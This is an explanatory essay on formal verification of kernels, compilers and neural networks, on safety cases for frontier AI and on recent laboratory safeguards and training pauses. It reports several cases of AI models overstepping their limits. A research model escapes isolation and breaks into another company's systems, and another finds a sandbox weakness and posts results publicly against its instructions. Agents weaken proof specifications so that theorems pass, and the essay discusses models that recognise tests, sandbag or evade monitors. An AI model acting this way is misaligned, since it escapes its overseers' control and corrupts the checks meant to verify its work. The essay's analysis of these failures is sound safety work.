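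Specifications are easy to get wrong even for simple tasks. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post from the team behind the seL4 operating-system kernel, gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only a list of the right length in ascending order, a program could meet it by ignoring its input and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. If every number in the output must also come from the input, a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require that each number appear as often in the output as in the input.

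### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the computer. In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished proving that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, meets its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, their research group. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine. The researchers wrote about 165,000 lines of proof by hand.

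Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for proof | 9 |
| Specifications | about 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Later proofs about security | 4.1 |
| Later proof that the compiled program matches the C | 2 |

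The work in the first four rows cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line now that the tools exist. An industry rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a less demanding security certificate.

How much the proof added depends on the comparison. It multiplied the work on seL4 by about six, not counting the general tools. The other comparison is with Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel that took about 6 person-years to write. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts seL4's cost per line at only two to three times Pistachio's. This second comparison is fair only if the work done for the proof is also what made seL4 so quick to write.

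*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a specification twice as long needs about four times the work. Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of seL4's code but broke many properties that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.

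The verified seL4 kernel was about 21% slower than the team's fastest unverified version at passing short messages between programs, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why they couldn't verify the faster version, but engineers find optimisations more quickly than they can prove them correct.

The proof had a larger effect on interrupts, the signals devices send when they need attention. The kernel checks for them only at chosen points, because allowing them anywhere would have made the proof much harder. The team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, although the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimated that seL4 could get down to about 60 without the requirement for proof. Half a millisecond is fast enough for many control systems, but not all. The verified kernel also ran on only one processor core.

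### Whether proof improved the design

Before the team began to verify the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in it. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. The 16 didn't come from a testing campaign like those for airliner software, so the comparison exaggerates proof's advantage over good testing.

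The evidence that proof led to a better design is weaker. Klein and colleagues say the proof repeatedly forced them to find the simplest approach. For most calls, for example, the kernel first checks that the request is allowed and then carries it out in a way that cannot fail, so it never has to undo half-finished work. The team also wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C, and believe this saved time overall. That is plausible, since they wrote the kernel in about a third of the time that Pistachio took. But they could learn from earlier kernels, and nobody built a second seL4 without the proof to compare. The slow interrupts also show that a design can be easier to prove correct but worse for users.

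Engineers can also prove an existing design correct, and find bugs in the process. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small kernel that MIT uses for teaching, and found ten bugs in it. They fixed the bugs and changed little else, but they removed a command that lists the running programs. The command bypassed the kernel's locks so that students could use it even when the kernel had frozen, and this was incompatible with the proof.

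### CompCert and the use of proof in aviation

A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program go wrong. CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that CompCert consists of about 6,000 lines for the compiler itself, 4,000 that define the languages involved and 32,000 of proof.

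Researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers by generating random C programs, compiling them and looking for wrong results. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Early on, they found some mistakes in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. After Leroy's team corrected these, the researchers used about six years of processor time on further tests and found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. Because they tested all the compilers in the same way, this is much better evidence for proof than a good safety record alone.

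Leroy reported in 2009 that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with the widely used GCC compiler at its second level of optimisation. But CompCert could make aviation programs faster, because developers of the most critical flight software often turn compiler optimisation off so that reviewers can match the machine code to the source. When engineers tried CompCert on Airbus flight-control software, worst-case execution times were about 12% shorter than with the existing compiler with optimisation off. The proof gave the engineers a reason to trust optimisations they would otherwise have had to give up.

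DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C published in 2011, lets developers use proof in place of some of the tests DO-178C requires. For the valve that balances an aircraft's fuel tanks, a tester would try a few differences in weight around the limit, while a proof can cover every pair of readings the sensors can send. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must justify each assumption. If proof replaces the tests that would have measured code coverage, the developer must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended.

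Some tests on the real flight computer are still necessary, because a proof about the source code doesn't show that the hardware behaves as modelled. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380. DO-333 doesn't help much with bad requirements, which were the problem on the 737 MAX.

### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Nobody can write a specification for recognising a cat, because nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels. Researchers instead prove a narrower property called certified robustness, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines as a guarantee that no disturbance below a stated size can push a network's output outside a tolerance. For an image classifier, this means that the label stays the same, though it may still be wrong.

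One method limits how quickly the network's output can change as the image changes. If a disturbance can change each label's score by no more than the disturbance's own size, and "cat" leads "dog" by 0.4, no disturbance smaller than 0.2 can reverse them, because "cat" would lose less than 0.2 and "dog" would gain less than 0.2. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying a single image may take tens of thousands of runs of the network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says these two methods currently give the best results for the usual measure of disturbance.

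The results are still poor. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports results for BRONet, a 2025 network with 75 million parameters (the numbers set by training), on a standard set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. BRONet labels 41.2% of the photographs correctly. Its labels are both correct and certified for 29.0% of them at the smallest disturbance in the comparison, and for 12.1% at the largest. Networks without certificates can label more than 85% correctly, although much of that comes from training on larger collections of images.

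The disturbances are also tiny. The smallest could change one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 12,288 values in one of these photographs, it would change each by about a third of a step. The largest, spread the same way, would change each by about one step. *Science of Safe AI* points out that real disturbances come from things like rain and fog, which these measures don't describe.

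*LipNeXt* extends the method to networks with more than a billion parameters. But enlarging the network further and training it on extra data raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its certified accuracy. The approach is poorly suited to language, because a small change such as adding "not" should change the answer.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to prove guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. It requires a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable and a world model of how the AI's actions lead to effects, including what is uncertain. The result should be a certificate that others can audit and that gives a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a specified harm.

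The main objection is that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require predicting its effects throughout the human body, and proving that a piece of political advice won't cause harm would require predicting how millions of people might react to it.

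Supporters of the approach can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate if its errors are on the safe side. Mobileye's rule for safe distances, for example, assumes hard braking by the car in front instead of predicting what its driver will do. A monitor can also detect events that the model ruled out and hand control to a simpler system. Developers could start with tasks they already know how to model.

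These replies are convincing for a machine with a limited job and a safe way to stop, but much weaker for a general assistant. If a proof has to allow for everything a reader might do with an answer, the assistant can hardly say anything. And if a harmful design has already left the system, it is too late to switch to a fallback. So the guarantee seems achievable mainly for restricted products, which lose capability through the restriction. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to Donaldson, its 2026 call for proposals is for verified cybersecurity software. Such software is far easier to specify than the effects of an AI on society.

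### Whether verification is computationally impossible

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the more sweeping argument that checking the safety of a capable AI is computationally intractable. The proof starts with a logical formula and builds a system that is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of its inputs. A fast method for checking the safety of every possible system would therefore also give a fast method for checking every such formula. Checking such formulas is a coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for it exists.

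The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every system, but it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to verify. The general problem is even harder for ordinary programs, because no method, however slow, can decide every interesting question about every program. People have still proved seL4 and CompCert correct, because each proof had to cover only one program, which they could design to make the proof easier.

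Yao argues that even if worst cases are rare, a capable AI would seek out the situations in which it can do harm. That is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every input. But the theorem is about the worst system that someone could be asked to check, and a developer can choose to build a different one.

The theorem also applies only when the tolerated error rate is lower than the smallest nonzero error rate the system could have, so the system must make no errors. Yao says the result still holds if society tolerates an error rate of one in a billion. If every input is equally likely, that is true only when there are fewer than a billion possible inputs, and a computer could try them all.

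Yao has a point about the systems laboratories build today. Nobody designs a large language model to make proof easy, and a malicious developer could hide a trigger that is practically impossible to find. So a regulator who wanted proof would have to require the developer to supply it, and refuse systems that lacked it. Yao lists limiting capability in this way as one of three options.

### How far AI has lowered the cost of proof

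Proof used to be expensive mainly because people had to write it by hand. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) still showed two language models failing to prove a sample theorem from seL4. Later that year, people with AI agents were verifying whole systems:

- Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers.
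- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one researcher took five weeks to direct agents through a chain of verified components, from an application to the design of a processor.
- In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher guided agents that wrote and verified a program for running JavaScript. The first version took about ten working days.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software, estimates that the cost has fallen by a factor of 20–40. The xv6 figures are consistent with this. If both researchers worked full-time, they spent about 0.56 person-years, including the time to develop their method. The seL4 proof and its tools took 20.5 person-years, or about 28 times as much per line. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores and models the hardware in much more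 detail, but it doesn't show that one program can't spy on another.

Keeping a proof up to date also takes less work than it used to. Kaashoek and Zeldovich adapted theirs to 26 new versions of xv6. A typical update took 35 minutes of the agents' time, and the longest took about 12 hours. Most of these changes were small, so they aren't directly comparable to the seL4 feature that took a person-year.

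Nobody has to trust the AI to get these savings, because the proof checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. But as Donaldson points out, the checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. The security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* included an encoder that passed every check but worked for only one of its possible settings.

Agents can also make a theorem easier to prove by weakening the specification, as they sometimes did early in the xv6 project, but this can make the theorem worthless. One version of the theorem about surviving a power cut assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it couldn't show that anyone's files would survive. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

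The model also needs checking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator and other reference machines, and found 35 differences from their model. One of the more serious differences was that the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's could reorder them. They corrected the model and the proof.

All this takes human attention. To know what the main xv6 theorem means, a reader has to understand the official model of the processor and 4,627 lines of definitions, which are not much shorter than the kernel itself. Writing the main specification for seL4 took about four months, out of roughly 11.5 person-years of work specific to that kernel. If AI had done all the rest, the human work would have fallen by a factor of about 35. Any further reduction would have had to come from the specification, where mistakes are hardest to detect.

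For frontier AI, the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle than the work a proof requires. Donaldson's project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for their users. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the network's parameters and the preceding text determine mathematically what it should compute next. A proof could show that the software performs this calculation correctly and keeps each customer's data separate. The verified software would still deliver a dangerous answer if the network produced one.

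## Safety cases for frontier AI: what they argue and how they differ from certification

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI model will never do serious harm, so a laboratory that wants to justify releasing one has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. A safety case sets out how they fit together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective the system must meet, an argument that it does, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

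### A small safety case, step by step

Suppose a company wants to offer a small language model to anyone with a free account. One worry is that the model could help an unskilled person break into an organisation's computers. The company's top claim might be that the model will not materially help such a person over the next year.

Nobody can test this claim until the company defines its terms. "Unskilled" could mean someone who is comfortable with computers but has never worked in security. "Materially" could mean raising the chance of a successful attack by more than one percentage point.

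The company also has to decide what to compare the model with. If it compares the model with everything already available, including competitors' latest models, each new model may seem to add very little even as attackers gain a great deal over several years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this problem for biological and chemical threats by comparing the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

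The claim also specifies the setting. In this example, people use the model through the company's website, and nobody outside the company has a copy. The claim doesn't cover a stolen copy, which a thief could retrain.

The argument could be that an attack has several stages and the attacker has to complete all of them. If the model leaves one necessary stage as hard as before, the whole attack stays about as hard as before. This requires four sub-claims:

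| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people cannot complete one necessary stage | Outside experts' study of past attacks | Attackers can pay a criminal to do that stage |
| The model does not get them through it | A randomised trial, with and without the model | Volunteers give up sooner than real attackers |
| The trial brought out the model's full ability | Specialists try to get better results from it | The model held back, or the specialists missed a technique |
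| This will stay true for a year | A safety margin and a date for new tests | Someone finds a much better way to use the model |

Suppose 300 volunteers attempt the hard stage with the model's help and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%, which just meets its definition. But if 10,000 unskilled people tried in a year, up to about 100 of them could get through that stage. That might be tolerable if each could only disrupt a small business for a day, but it would be absurd to accept the same figure for a weapon that could kill thousands.

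Confidence also shrinks as the argument gets longer. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims, the four 5% doubts could add up to 20%, leaving 80% confidence in the top claim.

A single discovery can invalidate the whole safety case. For example, a specialist might find a better way to use the model and get it to complete the hard stage in 4 of 20 attempts. The earlier trial result would still be correct, but it would no longer support the top claim, because attackers could find the same method. The company could then restrict the model, add safeguards and make a different argument, or keep the model off the market.

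Buhl and colleagues sketch a larger case of the same kind, for a model with a trillion parameters. The case allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompting and for some further training. If the model goes beyond that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. They define the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

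That limit is about 88 times stricter than the FAA's figure of one in a billion per flight hour, which would allow about one catastrophe every 114,000 years for each failure condition on an aeroplane that never landed. By the rule of three, demonstrating the AI limit directly would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Buhl and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, and a developer who adopted it would have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

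### Inability, safeguards and reliable behaviour

The small case above is an inability argument, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even if someone wants it to. Good evidence for this comes from people who try hard to prove it wrong. They should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it useful tools, and include experts who know what a real attacker would need.

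Inability arguments stop working as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, a public document about its abilities and risks. Participants worked on planning tasks related to biological weapons. Those with a version of the model without safeguards scored about 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous in practice, though it hadn't shown that it was.

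OpenAI has a similar rule. According to its framework, it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what a model can do. Both rules resemble a worst-case guarantee in that uncertainty counts against the product.

If a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards prevent people from using that ability. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. The main evidence is how much time and skill testers need to get past these safeguards, and how often the developer detects their attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) proposes using such results to estimate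 how many attackers would give up.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model, and 5% of them, or 50 people, would succeed if it had no safeguards. If safeguards make 90% of people give up, whether or not they would have succeeded, five successes remain. This estimate is weak because nobody knows how many people would try. Also, one person who finds an easy way around the safeguards can publish it, which would reduce the effort required for everyone, and the number of successes might return to nearly 50.

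The hardest argument to support is that the model will behave reliably even if it could cause harm and no one could stop it. Laboratories look for evidence in how they trained the model, how it behaves in many situations, and what it writes while reasoning. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not quite as well as people could.

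This can make a large number of tests provide much less evidence than it seems. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, then by the rule of three, it probably misbehaves at most 0.03% of the time. But if it recognised 9,000 of them as tests, only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit rises to 0.3%. If it recognised all of them, they set no limit. The developer usually doesn't know how many the model recognised, because it can notice a test without mentioning it.

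A model that recognises tests could also undermine an inability argument by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's framework puts a model that can do this when instructed in the lowest of three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A clean test result from such a model would provide very little evidence about its abilities or its intentions.

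Developers can delay this problem by arguing that a model isn't yet able to deceive them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. Google DeepMind researchers ran five tests of whether models could get round oversight and 11 tests of how well models understood their own situation. The models of the time did too poorly to be a serious threat, but this argument also stops working as models become more capable.

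### Why Buhl and colleagues recommend them

Buhl and colleagues see two main benefits in safety cases. Writing down the whole argument helps people inside and outside the company find gaps in it. Safety cases are also flexible, like other goal-based rules, because a developer can choose whatever evidence suits a new system. They note that safety cases spread through other industries after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s made people doubt that obeying design rules was enough.

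A safety case also goes beyond the safety frameworks that AI companies already had, because it requires a company to justify the safety of one particular model. A framework is a company's general policy, and might require extra safeguards once a model scores above a threshold on a certain test. In a safety case, the company has to explain why a model that scores below the threshold is safe enough without those safeguards. If it chose the threshold badly, it could follow its framework perfectly and still be unable to explain this.

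But Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities, and that companies and regulators need more people who can review the arguments. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety. Practitioners mostly think they do, which is encouraging, but people who write safety cases for a living are probably biased towards that view.

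The precedent from other industries counts for less if AI companies use the term "safety case" without the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues accept that techniques from aviation and nuclear power could help, but they argue that the AI researchers have left out much of what made safety cases useful in those industries.

### What critical-systems engineers would demand

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. The tests at the end are only one part of the evidence. An AI developer who only tests a finished model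 and finds no dangerous behaviour has much less evidence that it is safe.

They think developers should also consider risks before choosing a design or training method. For example, a new type of model might perform better but reason in a way that people can't read. A company that considered this only at release would already have paid to develop the model and would be reluctant to start again.

This criticism is mostly right, though following the advice would probably help AI developers less than it helps engine makers. Engineers know fairly well how a thicker blade affects an engine, but AI researchers are much less able to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Good records of their decisions therefore can't provide the same confidence.

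Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments. One published template places test results directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. The small case above would have the same gap if it went straight from "300 volunteers failed" to "the model is safe", without the sub-claims about hidden ability and later improvement.

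Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked on critical systems for decades. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly, often looking at the model without the people, tools and organisations around it. They also think developers haven't said clearly enough how much risk is tolerable. Critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones.

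*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) points out that classical assurance requires almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and argues that this is infeasible for machine learning. It proposes trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers do understand.

A simple monitor can do this for an automatic taxiing system. It's much harder with a language model, because judging whether an answer is harmful can take nearly as much understanding as writing it. The monitor may have to be another language model, which may have similar blind spots if it was trained in a similar way.

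### How a safety case becomes paperwork

A Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review published in 2009, concluded that work on the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the accident. But the people responsible assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

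Nancy Leveson thinks the method itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She argues that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Feakins and colleagues describe a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. Good ones do, but the Nimrod case shows that official channels can fail to stop a bad one.

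Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents written by people who know the system, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to change the attitude behind them. Some AI researchers have since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, with one side arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Reviewing both could still help with AI, because a second team might well find what the first had missed.

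Bloomfield and Rushby propose a different remedy, a method they call Assurance 2.0. Developers must record and investigate doubts that could defeat each claim, like those in the right-hand column of the table above. The record stays in the safety case, so a later reviewer can see which doubts the developers considered and why they dismissed them. This helps only if the developers list the doubts that really trouble them, and they could easily list weak ones instead.

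### What the AI laboratories do now

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out guidelines that cover training as well as release. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

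A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review should work. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent setting them out, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to stop every affected run.

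The written dissent is a good answer to Leveson because it assigns someone to find faults. The individual vetoes are also stronger than OpenAI's earlier arrangement under its *Preparedness Framework*, in which an advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. But everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI and has reasons to want the training to continue. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there is no record yet of how often anyone has used a veto.

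Dissents also depend on people being willing to write them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and warn that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, the dissents will probably be milder than they should be.

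OpenAI described its precautions more fully in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach.

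The account followed an incident in July 2026, when a research model escaped its isolation during a security test and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case would also have to cover the time people take to decide to give that order, which the 35 seconds doesn't include.

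Anthropic has published something closer to a complete safety case. In a pilot report in October 2025, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 sabotaging people's work was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion, but not with all of its reasoning.

Anthropic also plans to check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses to shape its models' behaviour, looking for serious conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It will describe the process in its Risk Reports. This is the kind of evidence from development that Feakins and colleagues want. However, the check is meant to catch conflicts that Claude can detect, so it may miss others.

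The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company publicly releases a model that reaches certain danger thresholds. It also requires one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets the thresholds itself and decides whether the case is good enough.

### What California and the European Union require

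California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

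The law doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. A company that published a weak framework and followed it honestly would probably comply. The law still has some value, because outsiders can criticise the framework and the state can punish a company that breaks its own promises.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. A company that signs the Code must decide what level of risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and not release a model whose risk exceeds that level. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. With some exceptions, it must also have independent outside experts evaluate the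 model.

The report to the AI Office amounts to a short safety case, with a top claim, evidence and some of the doubts that could defeat it. But the company chooses the acceptable level of risk, and doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither law requires a worst-case guarantee. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both, OpenAI promises to keep risks at "acceptable" levels but gives no maximum probability for any of them. It uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Aircraft certification also involves a lot of judgement, but it is used to decide whether the manufacturer has met a target that the regulator set.

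### Six differences from certification

Frontier AI differs from the older fields in ways that make the evidence in a safety case weaker:

| | Airliner software | Medical devices | Driverless cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable specification | Detailed written requirements | A stated medical use | Traffic law and a mapped area | Almost any task a user can describe |
| Known failure modes | Mostly known | Known for older types | Partly known | New ones appear with new abilities |
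| Failure data | Published accident investigations | Injury reports and recalls | Crash reports and miles driven | A few incident reports, no catastrophes |
| Independent reviewer | Aviation authority | FDA or notified body | Depends on the place | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Adversaries | Rarely relevant to the safety argument | Rarely relevant | Occasional | Constant, and perhaps the model itself |
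| Speed of change | Years or decades | Years, less for software | Frequent updates | Months or less |

The lack of a specification is a serious problem for a proof but less so for a safety case, because the developer only has to define the harms to avoid, not every correct answer. A limit such as "no more than 50 deaths" is clear enough, but connecting it to anything a developer can test is much harder. An aircraft engineer can trace a crash back through a failed valve to a line of code, while an AI developer has to guess how a conversation might lead to deaths months later.

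Even the list of harms is incomplete. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. An aircraft manufacturer that described its hazard categories that way would have trouble getting a flight-control system approved. Yet leaving these risks out until someone understood them properly would be worse.

Data on failures should improve. OpenAI says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm, and METR and another research organisation published their own reports on the Hugging Face break-in. But each new model is partly a new product, so its predecessor's record is a weaker basis for prediction than an airliner's early months of service.

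Companies and governments could most easily narrow the gap between safety cases and certification through outside review. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and Korbak and colleagues urged the company to keep that promise. Writing for OpenAI the same month, Lehane (2026) argued for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Unlike evaluators who work by invitation, nuclear regulators can refuse a licence.

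An average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from misuse of an AI model. Nobody is looking for the one situation in a million in which an aircraft component fails, but people will search for the one prompt in a million that gets past a model's safeguards, and whoever finds it can use it every time. Something closer to a worst-case claim would be more useful, though it's harder to support.

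Korbak and colleagues warn that models are getting harder to monitor and that the industry doesn't know how to safely use models it can't monitor. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't settled where the first threshold should be or how a laboratory would pass.

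Such details can take years to settle. Aviation's committee on machine learning began its standard in 2019 and still hasn't finished it. When it began, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which could barely produce a page of text on one subject.

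## What safeguards have cost AI laboratories so far

AI laboratories have begun to lose training time, use extra computing and restrict their products because of safeguards. These safeguards are only partial, and no laboratory has met a worst-case guarantee for a frontier model, so the figures don't measure what one would require. OpenAI's own standard in 2025 was to "sufficiently minimize" the risks from its most dangerous models, with no numerical limit. A worst-case guarantee would presumably require much greater sacrifices, if anyone could provide one at all.

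Nearly all the figures also come from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early interruption to a model that only the company's staff could use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only on OpenAI's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted them on a public website. OpenAI suspended staff access, built new tests and a new monitor, and restored limited access a few weeks before describing the episode on 20 July.

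On that same day, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of its test agents were taking part (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs individually to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

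A second problem appeared on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. By September, OpenAI had concluded that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

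| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Staff use of the long-running model | Limited use resumed by about the start of July |
| Late July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks |
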